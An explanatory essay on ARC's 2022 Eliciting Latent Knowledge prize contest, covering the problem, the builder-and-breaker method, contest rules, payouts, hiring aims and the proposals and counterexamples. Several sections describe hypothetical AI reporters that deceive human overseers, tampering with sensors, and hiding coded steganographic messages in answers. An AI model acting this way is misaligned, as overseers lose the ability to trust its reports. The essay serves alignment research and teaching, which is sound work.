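# The 2022 Eliciting Latent Knowledge Prize as a Way to Recruit and Train Alignment Researchers

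## The eliciting latent knowledge problem and the 2022 contest

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, ran the Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK) prize contest in January and February 2022. ARC paid members of the public for proposed solutions to ELK, an open problem in AI safety. The problem is how to train an AI model to report honestly what it knows, even when no human can check the answer. ARC also hoped to find people it might hire through the contest.

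Paul Christiano, who had earlier led work on language-model alignment at OpenAI, announced the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in April 2021, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center* page. By that December it had two research staff, Christiano and Mark Xu. *ARC is hiring!*, the center's job notice that month, described their work as theoretical and aimed at methods that would keep AI systems aligned with human interests, however large the models became and however they worked internally. The fullest account of the eliciting latent knowledge problem is a long report, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). Ajeya Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation.

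### The diamond in the vault

The report's main example is an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which holds a diamond. It has too many sensors and actuators for a person to operate well, so an AI operates them. The AI's central part is a predictor, a model that takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People look at these predictions and judge whether the outcome is good. Another model learns to imitate their judgments, and a search procedure then looks through many action sequences for one whose predicted footage would get a high rating.

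People rate plans by the camera footage, so a plan that only keeps a convincing picture of the diamond on the screen earns the same rating as one that keeps the diamond safe. In blogger Scott Alexander's version, told in Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the camera lens. The search could also find a plan that fools the camera without any thief. More cameras would help up to a point, but Christiano and colleagues did not want to rely on them. A capable enough planner might get around any set of sensors, and an owner who has to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the security system itself is already in a dangerous position.

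Yet the predictor's internal calculation contains the missing fact. Suppose it correctly predicts that the picture will still show the diamond in place after the thief has taken it. It could hardly do so unless its calculation took the tampering into account. This information about the tampering is the "latent knowledge" in the problem's name. If the people rating plans could use that calculation to find out whether the diamond was still in the room, they could reject the bad plan without understanding how the trick worked.

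### Two reporters with the same score

To get such answers, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposes adding a reporter, a second output attached to the predictor's network. The reporter uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions in ordinary language. It has to be trained on questions with correct answers, which people can supply only for situations they understand. The obvious plan is therefore to collect easy cases, for instance by having a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering would be clumsy enough to see. Researchers would train the reporter on these cases and hope that it would still answer honestly in the hard ones.

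This could produce two quite different reporters. To describe them exactly, Christiano and colleagues assumed that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables joined by arrows that show which variables depend on which. Such a net can be used to calculate how likely each unseen fact is, given the facts already seen. The two nets may describe the world with different variables. The predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there, while the human's has one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "out of the country".

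ARC wants the reporter to be a direct translator, which converts the values the predictor has computed into the human's variables. In the example, it searches the points in space until it finds the diamond, then picks the human description that covers that point. ARC fears that the reporter will instead be a human simulator, which discards nearly everything the predictor has computed and uses only the footage and the actions to calculate what a person who saw them would believe.

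Training on easy cases, where the person labeling the data is right, cannot distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator. Let *z* be the predictor's internal state, *v* the footage and *a* the actions. The direct translator answers a question *q* with T(*q*, *z*), and the human simulator answers it with H(*q*, *v*, *a*). The labeler also sees only the footage and actions, so every label equals H(*q*, *v*, *a*) by construction. Since the labeler is right on every easy case, H = T on all of them. Both reporters therefore match every label and have identical training loss (the measure of error that training drives down).

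| Situation | Is the diamond still there? | Human's belief | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vault stops the robber in plain view | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robber takes the diamond in plain view | No | No | No | No |
| Robber takes it behind a perfect fake image | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Only the third row distinguishes the honest reporter from the human simulator, and it cannot enter the training data with a correct label because the labeller would get it wrong. If the training data includes a mistaken label, the human simulator reproduces the mistake and scores better than the honest reporter. Christiano and colleagues set labelling errors aside for most of their analysis because they saw plausible ways to reduce them and thought the problem already looked hard without them.

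### Builder and breaker

ARC's working method is a game between a builder, who proposes a training strategy, and a breaker, who describes a case where it fails. The plan just described, and its failure, make up the first round:

1. The builder proposes a strategy, which here is to train the reporter on questions that people can answer with confidence.
2. The breaker proposes a test case, in which the predictor and the human use different Bayes nets.
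3. The builder names the reporter that training ought to produce in that case, the direct translator.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead, the human simulator.
5. The builder may answer that the scenario is implausible, by pressing for details until a contradiction appears or by arguing that training would find the good reporter after all.

In this round the builder has no convincing answer at the fifth step, so the strategy fails and the builder must find a new strategy. When the builder has a convincing answer, the breaker must look for a new case.

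To win, the breaker needs a counterexample in which the model understands the question, gives an answer that is plainly wrong about something concrete, and has the information to answer correctly. The best sign that it has this information is that it correctly predicts the visible effects of an event while answering that the event did not happen. Christiano and colleagues had no formal definition of knowledge and thought they did not need one as long as clear cases kept defeating every strategy. Quickly swapping the diamond for a fake is a clear case, but replacing its atoms one at a time over many years is not, because people could reasonably disagree about whether that is theft.

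The later rounds in the report get harder for both sides. The builder may, for example, have one person operate the vault, try to fool the onlookers, and then label the footage. That person knows about tricks the onlookers miss, so a reporter that imitates an onlooker now makes errors in training. The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates a human who checks for every trick a human could have thought of. This reporter matches the operator's labels but still fails when the AI uses a trick that depends on physics no human understands.

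After several rounds of this kind, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* concludes that better data alone would not be enough. It turns to regularizers, extra terms in the training objective that favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. A penalty on complexity could favour the direct translator, because it needs only something like a dictionary between two sets of concepts, while the human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But the dictionary grows with the predictor's net and the model of human reasoning does not, so the breaker can suppose a net large enough that the penalty selects the human simulator.

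ARC also required a solution to add only a little to the computation needed to train the predictor. This requirement lets the breaker object to a builder's proposal that AI assistants teach people everything the predictor has learned, because such teaching might take far more computation than training the predictor did.

All of these counterexamples rest on the worst-case standard, under which one plausible case of failure is enough to reject a strategy, however unlikely that case is. Christiano and colleagues did not expect a real model to be one tidy Bayes net, but they argued that a model could reason that way about some parts of the world, and that a sound method should still work if it did. They chose this standard partly because they worried that methods that work on AI of roughly human ability might stop working soon afterwards, with little warning and little time to find new ones.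 It was also practical, because they could test many strategies on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment. Holden Karnofsky (2022), a member of ARC's board, made much the same point in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*. He wrote that alignment theory offers few natural signs of whether an idea is any good, and that counting any failure as fatal at least lets researchers reject ideas quickly and move on.

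In the discussion under ARC's final results, one commenter called the worst-case standard a mistake that shut out the most promising directions. Data generally leave open what a model has learned, so a solution needs to assume some structure in the model, and it cannot do that if it must work for every possible model. This is a serious objection to the standard as a research strategy. The standard was convenient for a contest, however, because entrants could look for flaws in a proposal without a laboratory, and judges could reject a proposal by describing a single case in which it would fail. The drawback was that a losing idea might still be useful in practice.

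### The course of the contest

ARC released the report on 14 December 2021 and put up the job notice the same day. The release post, Alignment Research Center's *ARC's first technical report*, recommended the report as the clearest way to understand what ARC was working on. Readers began sending in ideas before there was a prize, and on 31 December Christiano posted counterexamples to some of them. These dates, in California time, come from LessWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* page, which indexes posts on the forum where ARC published its announcements.

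The Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened the contest on 3 January 2022. It had planned to start on job applications the same day, according to an earlier version of *ARC is hiring!*, and it also advertised research internships that day. In the announcement, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a training strategy that survived every counterexample it had listed so far. An entry could win $5,000 without solving the problem if it forced the breaker to come up with a new counterexample. The top prize was for an idea that ARC had not considered and that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. Once ARC had posted a counterexample under the announcement, later entries had to deal with it too. Four people who had already sent in proposals received retroactive prizes totaling $11,000.

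ARC first planned to judge entries until the end of January and reserved the right to stop sooner. One reader commented on *Prizes for ELK proposals* that the risk of an early close made it harder to justify spending time on an entry. ARC later set the deadline at 15 February. In another comment there, someone evidently from ARC wrote that the real cut-off was when they checked email the next morning, usually around ten. Karnofsky's essay, published on 5 January, urged people to enter even if they had no prospect of working at ARC.

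The Alignment Research Center (ARC) evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people who entered before an intermediate cut-off on 14 January. On 25 January, it announced in *ELK First Round Contest Winners* that eight people would receive a total of $70,000. It would have paid another $15,000 for Karnofsky's proposals, but his seat on the board made him ineligible.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) published the final results on 8 March 2022 in *ELK prize results*. ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each, totaling $274,000. Honorable mentions went to good proposals that a known or readily available counterexample could break. If each award went to a different proposal, about 16% of proposals won a prize and about 28% won either a prize or an honorable mention. The rate per person was probably higher, since some people submitted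 several proposals.

Excluding the honorable mentions, the 32 prizes totaled $250,000, an average of about $7,800. Most prizes must therefore have been near the bottom of the range, and none came close to the $50,000 on offer. Early entrants seem to have done better. The first round accounts for about 15% of the proposals and, if the final total includes it, about 26% of the money. This could be because the early entries were stronger or because judging standards had risen by February. ARC acknowledged that its standards were slightly inconsistent between the two halves of the contest and that it made many fuzzy judgment calls.

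The problem was still open when the contest ended. In the December report, Christiano had put the chance that a worst-case solution was possible at perhaps 50%. In March, Xu guessed about one in three in a comment on the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) results. These are rough estimates from two different people, so the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of the contest entries. Xu added that ARC had by then spent about nine months on ELK and had mostly ruled out a simple trick.

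## What ARC said the contest was for

Entrants could win money without solving ELK, so ARC presumably wanted something from the contest besides a solution. Board member Holden Karnofsky wrote in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* that the contest existed "mostly to find potential researcher hires" for ARC. ARC did not mention hiring in its official announcement two days earlier. It wrote that trying to solve ELK was a good way to "get into ARC's headspace", and that a major purpose of the contest was to support people until they understood the problem well enough to start contributing.

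### Hiring and teaching

Karnofsky reported a worry at ARC that potentially good hires were "selecting themselves out" because they overestimated how much experience the work required. He thought a general technical background was probably very important for anyone ARC might hire, but a background in alignment was not. He also thought much of what ARC needed was the ability to keep asking naive questions until the answers made sense.

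The worry had some basis. In the comments under *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, a machine learning engineer with about seven years' experience said they had come up with two strategies after two hours of reading but did not want to submit them for fear of wasting ARC's time. Ajeya Cotra, a co-author of the ELK report, and Mark Xu of ARC both replied that ARC would like to see the strategies.

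For readers with no prospect of a job at ARC, Karnofsky compared the exercise to visiting a charity before recommending it to donors, which doesn't settle the question but gives the visitor a better basis for judgment. He argued that people trying to bring others into alignment research ought to know what the research was like. His essay therefore also aimed to teach, although he put hiring first.

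ARC also gave a research reason for the contest. It had explored only a small fraction of the possible training strategies, and it thought many people could contribute to the search. But in the announcement it used the phrase "a major purpose" twice, once about helping people understand the problem and once about helping them understand ARC's methodology.

These accounts are largely compatible. Both Karnofsky and ARC wanted newcomers to take part and to learn to think about a training strategy the way ARC's researchers did. ARC might also want to hire anyone who learned to do this well. Recruiting and teaching compete mainly for staff time. Teaching takes longer, because a teacher has to explain what went wrong to a weak candidate whom an employer could reject after a quick look, and ARC had only two researchers for both tasks.

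ARC's reason for leaving hiring out of the announcement is less clear. It may have seen no need to repeat a public job notice, or it may not have wanted to put off people who weren't looking for a job. Karnofsky and ARC were both writing to attract entrants, so neither text is as good evidence of ARC's aims as an internal plan would be. Xu replied to readers' comments on Karnofsky's essay without disputing his description, which is weak evidence that ARC accepted it. Hiring seems to have been a main aim, and teaching seems to have been both an aim in itself and a way to produce people to hire.

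### What the rules rewarded

The Alignment Research Center listed nine features of a hard case to show entrants what a proposal had to handle to win the $5,000 prize. For example, the predictor's model of the world could be arbitrarily larger than the human's, and after some kinds of tampering no further action would reveal that anything was wrong. A proposal had to work when all nine features were present, or include an argument that some of them were impossible or inconsistent with each other. This rule rewarded people for reading closely and checking an idea against many conditions at once, rather than for finding a method that would probably work on real models.

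ARC held proposals that relied only on better training data to a higher standard. It expected anyone who proposed a regularizer to have in mind at least one concrete case with all nine features in which the regularizer favored the direct translator. ARC also warned that the breaker would often imagine a model that had learned to do exactly what the training objective rewarded. The entrant then had to explain why training would not produce such a model, or why the approach would work even if it did.

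This advice was useful teaching because people who followed it would be practicing ARC's way of working. It also favored people who already accepted ARC's view of the problem. Selecting for this made sense for two researchers looking for a colleague, but it was less obviously good for the field, because someone who rightly rejected the worst-case standard had no clear way to win.

The $50,000 prize was only for ideas that were new to ARC. Entrants could read the published report, but they could not know everything Christiano and Xu had thought of and set aside, so winning took some luck as well as originality. On Metaculus, 25 forecasters gave the prize a 31% chance of being awarded (*Will an Eliciting Latent Knowledge prize of $50,000 be awarded?*, 2022).

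ARC offered amounts between these two for promising ideas that it had already considered. This rule makes much more sense as a way to find and encourage researchers than as a way only to buy research, because ARC already had the ideas. A person who independently reaches an idea that ARC's staff found promising has shown that they can do similar work. ARC said it wanted to support people who were learning to contribute, so it did not reward only ideas that were new to it.

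ARC offered prizes in the same range for proposals that clarified the problem or came with new counterexamples. An entrant could describe a broad approach and then show why every version of it would fail. People who were better at finding flaws than at inventing strategies could therefore win, and finding flaws was half of ARC's working method. ARC did not pay separately for each proposal from the same person. It guaranteed at least what the person's best entry would have earned alone, but warned that it might not pay much more, so entrants had little to gain from sending in many weak ideas.

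If several people submitted similar ideas, ARC could post the idea publicly, with credit, alongside a counterexample that every later entry had to overcome. This kept ARC from paying repeatedly for the same idea and gave everyone else a worked example to learn from. It also made a prize a less reliable sign of ability, because two equally able people could get different results depending on when they entered. A proposal that would have qualified in early January could fail in February because someone else had submitted something similar in between.

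ARC invited entrants to ask clarifying questions, however "dumb", and promised to do its best to answer them all. People could also email a rough outline and get one of five verdicts, from "this qualifies" to "this definitely doesn't qualify", with a middle verdict that named an issue to fix. ARC warned that it might run out of time if too many people wrote in. The offer suited the people Karnofsky was worried about, since someone with doubts could test an idea before spending a week on it. ARC could also have learned from these exchanges how a person responded to criticism, which it could not learn from a finished entry, but it did not say that it planned to use them this way.

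ARC kept the final decision on prizes and admitted that its rules were not fully precise. In a short study of large alignment prizes later in 2022, the research organization Rethink Priorities credited Xu with the view that participants should clearly understand what a winning proposal requires, and that winning should not depend on a few alignment researchers thinking the proposal will work. The $5,000 rule meets that standard fairly well because entrants could compare their ideas with a published list, but the larger prizes meet it less well because they depended on what ARC found promising. Employers have to rely on that kind of judgment anyway, but it made the contest a riskier use of time for anyone who mainly wanted the money.

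### The jobs on offer

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hoped to hire one or two researchers in early 2022. Its job notice welcomed people with no research background or with a background in another field. ARC most wanted people who were excited about proposing algorithms and counterexamples like those in the ELK report. A good candidate might already have some ideas about ELK, "even if they don't work". ARC also mentioned experience in designing algorithms or proving theorems, broad knowledge of mathematics and computer science, and having thought a lot about alignment. It said it did not mind reading many applications and encouraged people to apply if in doubt.

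The selection process changed slightly during the round. In December, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) planned a series of one- to two-hour interviews, followed by a day-long paid work sample. A later version of the notice described a single two-hour remote interview, followed by a day on site in Berkeley. ARC preferred to add a longer trial if the candidate could do one. Full-time salaries ranged from $150,000 to $400,000 a year, depending on experience. In a separate notice, ARC offered one- to three-month internships at $15,000 a month to undergraduates, graduate students and anyone considering a career change.

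Entrants who invented a training strategy and then looked for a case that would break it were doing a small part of what researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) did. Answering a question under its notice on the EA Forum, ARC explained that it thought of many possible algorithms and could almost always rule them out without running an experiment, so its researchers worked mostly with pen and paper. It called its style "algorithm-first", in contrast to the "understanding-first" style of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older alignment organization.

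But ARC did not say in the job notices or the contest announcement how a prize would affect an application. Job applicants had to fill in a separate form. ARC might have used the contest to screen candidates, or only to attract people who would then apply in the normal way.

ARC eventually awarded $274,000 in prizes, which is almost exactly the midpoint of its salary range, or about one researcher's pay for a year. Christiano and Xu also spent time reading 197 proposals. That is a lot of money and time to spend on filling one or two positions, but it is easier to justify if ARC also valued what the entrants learned or the ideas they sent in.

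### A benchmark of thirty hours

One reader of Karnofsky's essay wanted to know whether entering would take hours, days or weeks. Among those who replied was Mark Xu, who described how quickly a promising person might get somewhere. The example was someone with a fairly technical background, such as an undergraduate degree in mathematics or computer science, who had not really engaged with alignment before. Xu would consider this person a "pretty good fit" for alignment research if they came up with a decent proposal after roughly:

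- 10 hours of engaging with the ELK report
- 10 hours of thinking about it and clearing up confusions, perhaps by asking questions
- 10 hours of trying to come up with a proposal

Xu set a stricter standard of two to eight hours for people who had already thought about alignment a lot, and expected many existing alignment researchers to need less than one hour.

Xu claimed that anyone who produced a decent proposal in the given time might be a good alignment researcher, but added that failing to produce one did not show that a person was not a good fit. A capable person might fail because they had too little free time, got stuck on a dense report, had an unlucky month, or were better at experiments than at abstract puzzles.

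If producing a decent proposal makes it more likely that someone is a good fit, failing to produce one must make it less likely, but the drop can be very small. As an invented example, suppose that 10% of the people who try are good fits, and that 30% of the good fits produce a decent proposal but only 3% of the others do. Success then raises the chance that someone is a good fit from 10% to about 53%, while failure lowers it only to about 7%. Because 70% of the good fits fail, an employer who considered only successful entrants would miss most of the people worth hiring.

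This one-way reading fits ARC's worry about people who ruled themselves out. A strict 30-hour test would have discouraged hesitant people further, but Xu gave them a reason to try and told them not to conclude much from a failure. This was still only one researcher's expectation, offered without data on how people who met the standard had gone on to perform. Xu also didn't define "decent", so it is unclear whether a decent proposal had to be good enough for a prize.

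### The value of an entrant's time

In a comment under *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, Cotra answered the same reader by estimating what entering would have been worth to her if she had started with the finished report. She thought she would need about 10 hours to read it and ask enough questions to reach an initial idea, and about 10 more to turn that idea into an algorithm with a counterexample. She estimated that this work would give her about a 50% chance of winning $5,000.

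If she could repeat this many times, she would win once in every two attempts, so each prize would take 40 hours of work:

20 hours ÷ 0.5 = 40 hours per prize

$5,000 ÷ 40 hours = $125 per hour

Cotra thought the true figure was significantly higher than $125 an hour, because she also had some chance of a larger prize. ARC's salaries come to between $75 and $200 an hour, assuming a 2,000-hour working year, and its intern pay to about $90. By her estimate, ARC was offering entrants roughly what it paid its own staff, but an entrant had an even chance of getting nothing.

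Cotra warned that she was an unusual case. She had studied computer science, although her daily work was mostly writing, and she had spent about 100 hours co-writing the report. She had also talked to Christiano a lot, which she called an unfair advantage. Her estimate assumed that she was coming to the finished report fresh, but she had already learned from those conversations, so a newcomer had good reason to expect lower odds.

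The final results suggest that the odds were indeed lower for most people. ARC paid an average of about $1,390 per proposal, counting the honorable mentions and the proposals that won nothing. If every proposal had taken 20 hours, entrants would have earned about $70 an hour on average. The real figure could be well above or below that, since some proposals probably took an hour and others a week or more. $70 an hour would be a decent rate for a beginner who is also learning, if they can afford the risk of earning nothing.

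Neither ARC nor Karnofsky said in advance how many hires, or how much learning, would make the contest worth its cost, so there is no target to measure the results against. Hiring an awardee would not by itself show that the contest had worked as recruitment, because ARC had advertised its jobs nearly three weeks before it offered any prizes, and the same person might have applied anyway. The teaching aim is also difficult to judge, because anyone could learn the builder and breaker method from the report without entering.

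## The proposals and the counterexamples ARC published

ARC taught its method in writing as well as through the contest. Besides the ELK report, readers could study Christiano's December post of counterexamples, the contest announcement and the results post. Together these texts explain how more than two dozen training strategies could fail. The announcement described the imaginary situation in which every entry had to work, and the results post applied the same reasoning to the submissions.

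### The situation an entry had to survive

The nine features in the Alignment Research Center's announcement describe a single bad situation. ARC had identified most of them by finding cases where earlier strategies failed, so the features are easier to understand alongside those strategies.

In this situation the predictor's concepts do not match human ones. Even a correct dictionary between the two can be very complex, and a human concept can depend on a fixed fraction of the predictor's variables, however many there are. For example, if the predictor had ten trillion variables and the diamond's location depended on one in a thousand of them, an honest answer would draw on ten billion. Christiano and colleagues worried more about messy mismatches than tidy ones, and pointed to large language models, which contain some structures that researchers can recognize and many that they cannot.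 They doubted that the mismatch would be a tidy one, such as an AI that thinks in atoms where people think in solid objects.

One reader suggested rewarding the AI for using concepts that people share. The reply, in the comments on the Alignment Research Center's announcement, was that an AI using concepts people can't understand might predict better, so a developer who accepted the restriction could lose out to one who ignored it.

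The human simulator needs little computation. Its model of human reasoning is simpler than the predictor's model of the world, but good enough to answer any question a person would think of asking. So neither the penalty on complexity nor a penalty on computing time rules it out. Christiano and colleagues had hoped that a direct translator could save time by looking up results the predictor had already worked out, while a human simulator would have to reason through the human's whole picture of the world. That saving helps only if training includes questions that are hard for the human simulator and easier for the direct translator. An encrypted message, for example, would not help because it would stump both. The announcement allowed that an entrant might find a way to generate hard enough questions.

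Another proposal penalizes the reporter for waiting until late in the predictor's calculation to answer. The predictor may work out that a robber has taken the diamond before it works out what the camera will show, so an honest reporter could answer early. Christiano and colleagues' counterexample is a careful robber who first rigs the camera and then steals the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the robber has rigged the camera, it is clear that no human will believe the diamond is gone, but not yet whether it will be. A reporter that stops at this point to reduce the penalty answers that the diamond is safe. The counterexample therefore depends on the assumption that a model can sometimes predict what people will believe before it works out the truth.

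A human simulator needs only the footage and the actions, so it would still give sensible answers if someone rearranged the rest of the predictor. One proposal is therefore to penalize reporters that work with many different predictors. The breaker's reporter avoids the penalty by including a description of the original predictor and giving nonsense answers when used with one that doesn't match. This description can be short even for an enormous predictor, just as a few physical laws can describe a simulation with a vast number of atoms. In its announcement, ARC assumes that the predictor has such a description.

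The remaining features concern tampering. Much of the reasoning behind them comes from the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, in which Christiano responded to ideas from four people. Their ideas relied on the hope that extra sensors or new experiments would expose tampering and that hidden tampering would resemble some visible kind.

Christiano countered the first hope by imagining tiny machines that take apart the objects in the room and replace them with fakes. If someone broke an egg as a test, the machines could imitate the sound of cracking and produce a yolk. Asking another AI to design a revealing experiment might not help either, because the experiment could tamper with the sensors and produce alarming evidence even in an untouched room. Counting the experiment's steps could distinguish the two cases if exposing old tampering took fewer steps than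 tampering from scratch. Christiano's counterexample was an AI that spends 10*N* + 100 steps on tampering that takes *N* steps to undo. After 200 steps of tampering, undoing it takes only 10. After 2,100 steps, undoing it takes 200, which is longer than a small new act of tampering would take, so the step count would make the most heavily tampered room look the safest.

Christiano's counterexample to the second hope was an AI that begins by installing a device to cut the power to its own motors unless its next 50,000 actions match a preset code. If anyone changes one of those actions, the device stops the AI before any tampering happens, so there is no clumsy version of the plan for people to recognize. Christiano claimed only that such failures were possible, and left it to the builder to show that they were impossible.

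### Rewarding answers that vary

The breaker's most general tactic, which the announcement had revealed, was to show that you "get what you train for". The builder picks a score to reward because honest answers do well on it, so the breaker looks for an easier way to do at least as well without answering honestly.

When two situations have identical footage but the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other, only the direct translator's answer changes. According to the Alignment Research Center's results post, this difference between the two reporters led some entrants to propose rewarding reporters whose answers are hard to predict, or whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes.

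The breaker's reporter gets its variation from an apparently random choice instead. It calculates which situations a person watching the footage would think possible, and how likely each would seem. It then picks one of those situations, using the predictor's internal state as a random seed (a starting number from which a program makes apparently random choices), and answers as if that situation were true.

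Suppose a viewer would give the diamond a 70% chance of being safe. The reporter could turn the predictor's state into a number from 1 to 100, then answer "yes" for 1 to 70 and "no" for the rest. These answers earn the reward because they change with the predictor's state and are hard to guess, but they have nothing to do with the diamond. The reporter still matches the labels on the training questions because the viewer is confident about those, which leaves only one answer to choose.

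Picking at random adds little computation to simulating a human. If the human simulator needs much less computation than the direct translator, the randomized version does too. The builder has confused an answer that depends on the predictor's state with an answer that reports what the state contains. ARC had already listed this counterexample, so it gave the best proposals of this kind only honorable mentions.

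### Rewarding answers that help another AI

The largest group of awardees proposed rewarding useful information instead of mere variation. The results post groups names by type of proposal, and 16 of the 28 individuals and teams listed appear under this type.

The builder adds a second AI, gives it the reporter's answers, and rewards the reporter when those answers help the second AI with some task. The task was usually to guess the predictor's activations, the numbers that make up its internal state. In other versions, the second AI had to predict later observations, or to attack or defend the sensors. Randomized answers can do badly on such tasks if the second AI has limited computing power. The random choices came from the predictor's state, so the answers contain information about it, but recovering the state from them may take too much computation.

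The breaker's next reporter uses steganography, hiding a coded message in answers that look ordinary. It can encode the message by choosing between phrasings that mean the same thing, or by answering arbitrarily when the human can't settle the question. It needs only a simple convention that the second AI can also learn.

An invented example gives a sense of how much such a code could carry. Suppose the reporter answers 20 yes-or-no questions that the human cannot settle. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible patterns of answers, so the reporter can send 20 bits of information about the predictor's activations. Now suppose that the true answer to each question is "no" 90% of the time, independently of the others. Because honest answers are then fairly predictable, each carries less than half a bit:

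−(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits

Twenty honest answers would carry about 9.4 bits, less than half as much as the coded ones. If the reporter could also choose among four equivalent wordings for each answer, each answer could carry another 2 bits, adding 40 bits in total.

Entrants commonly blocked this code in two ways. One was to restrict the answers, either by removing the choice of wording or by asking only questions with a few possible answers. The other was to require the answers to be consistent with each other. If only 1,024 of the million patterns in the example were consistent, the limit would fall from 20 bits to 10. The reporter would also have to find a consistent set of answers that encoded its message, and the second AI would have to decode it. That could take more computation than honest translation, which would give honest translation the kind of advantage the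 announcement had invited entrants to look for.

In *ELK contest submission*, Victoria Krakovna, Varma and Kumar built the idea into the predictor, which had to make its forecasts by questioning the reporter. A reporter that only simulated a human would lose information the predictor needed. To discourage coded answers, they proposed penalties on long or unpredictable answers and on language that did not sound human. One of them later told a reader that a penalty on unpredictability should deal with simple codes, if coded answers are less predictable than true ones, but would not solve the general problem.

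In general, a reporter can follow all these rules and still send a message. It encodes the message in its choice of a complete possible world that a human would find believable. Any detail that the observations leave open can carry part of the message. ARC's simplest example was the far side of the moon, where events have no bearing on the other answers. A builder could avoid that by asking only relevant questions. But when tampering is possible, the footage also leaves many relevant details open, including whether tampering has occurred. When asked whether the diamond is safe, the reporter might then answer "yes" only because the code requires a "yes" at that point.

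ARC conceded that there might be no practical way to compute such a code in general, but its worst-case standard required one only in some cases. A real system has since provided a little evidence on how likely these codes are. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model at Anthropic to describe another model's activations in text, and a third to rebuild the activations from the text alone. The score rewarded accurate rebuilding, much as the most common version of the contest proposal would have.

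In some early runs, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the rebuilding improved, so the two models had evidently found a code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then trained the models on ordinary summaries first and penalized later drift from that starting point. They did not see the problem again, although they thought it would probably return with enough further training. They also deleted individual claims from the descriptions and found that losing a true claim hurt the rebuilding more than losing a false one. The result was noisy, but it suggests that the rebuilding relied partly on the text's meaning. The experiments show that a simple code is a real risk and that a sensible starting point can delay it, but they provide much less evidence about ARC's harder case, in which a powerful reporter tells a believable and consistent lie.

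### Where ARC drew the line for a prize

ARC gave honorable mentions to entries that a simple code could break. It reasoned that a reporter can almost always vary its wording or answer unsettled questions arbitrarily, so the breaker could use such a code without assuming anything more about the world. It gave prizes to entries that blocked simple codes, because the breaker could defeat these only by assuming that the world contained convenient details in which to hide a message. ARC called this a "substantive additional pessimistic assumption".

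ARC judged how much the breaker had to add to the imagined situation. But the nine features in the announcement did not mention hidden messages, so an entrant could have thought that forcing the breaker to bring them up was enough for a prize. Under ARC's standard, one entrant could receive $1,000 and another with the same central idea at least $5,000, depending on whether they had noticed the easy code and blocked it.

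It was not always clear whether the breaker had assumed something new. Some entrants proposed that the reporter read as little of the predictor as possible. ARC's counterexample had the same structure as one in the ELK report but was not technically identical. ARC was slightly unsure whether such entries deserved prizes, but most of them included other ideas that required a more complicated counterexample.

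### Training a series of reporters

Another prize-winning approach tried to keep a reporter honest as the predictor improves. The builder trains a series of predictors, *M*₁ to *M*ₙ, each slightly more capable than the last, and a reporter for each. The training objective rewards simple changes from each reporter to the next, rather than a simple final reporter. With a weak enough predictor, direct translation may be the easiest way to answer questions, so the first reporter has a good chance of being honest. After that, a small update to the direct translator should be simpler than replacing it with a human simulator.

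Penalizing each change to the reporter, rather than the complexity of the final reporter, addresses the counterexample to a plain complexity penalty. In an invented example, the predictor grows through 100 stages, updating the direct translator adds 1 unit of complexity at each stage, and a human simulator takes 20 units. A penalty on the final reporter favors the human simulator, since the direct translator ends up at about 100 units. With a penalty on each change, the direct translator is kept despite being five times as complex, because each update adds only 1 unit and switching to the human simulator would take 20.

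The breaker answers that a predictor may acquire a completely different way of predicting. The results post illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. A predictor could calculate every cell, or it could track gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid. There may be no natural halfway point between these two methods, but a predictor can still move gradually from one to the other by averaging their forecasts and giving the new method little weight at first.

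The reporter cannot change so gradually. To stay honest, it needs a whole new translator as soon as the new method appears, even though the method hardly affects the forecasts yet. In the example, that translator adds 40 units of complexity while simulating a human for the new part adds only 20, so training will favor the simulator. The finished reporter might then be honest about facts the predictor stores in the old way and repeat human beliefs about the rest.

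A builder might reply that a good predictor would develop its own translator between the two methods, perhaps using cells for an important region and gliders elsewhere, and that the reporter could reuse it. ARC answered that in its hard cases direct translation is already more complex than either method, so the predictor might improve faster by refining the new method than by learning to translate. This further assumption may well be false of many real models. But the exchange shows a condition on a view that ARC described as common among machine learning researchers, that a model trained to be honest early will stay honest because that takes only small updates. The view holds only if the model's way of representing the world also changes in small steps.

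### The other families

ARC sorted about 90% of the submissions into families. The table lists the remaining families that ARC discussed at length. Proposals for detecting human prediction earned honorable mentions, and the results post lists the others under prizes.

| Strategy | Why it might favor the direct translator | A counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity: penalize answers that jump when the world barely changes | As a robber puts up a fake screen faster and faster, a viewer's belief flips once the screen goes up between two frames, while the truth hardly changes | The predictor may store facts as sentences, in which adding "not" is a tiny change to the text and a huge change to the world |
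| Reading few activations | An honest answer needs the facts behind the footage, while an imitation needs the footage itself | It sometimes takes fewer activations to determine what a human will believe than what is true |
| Compression: shrink the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | The compressed state might keep the answers but lose the detail needed to guess human beliefs | The compressor can simulate the human itself and build its code around the human's beliefs, mistakes included |
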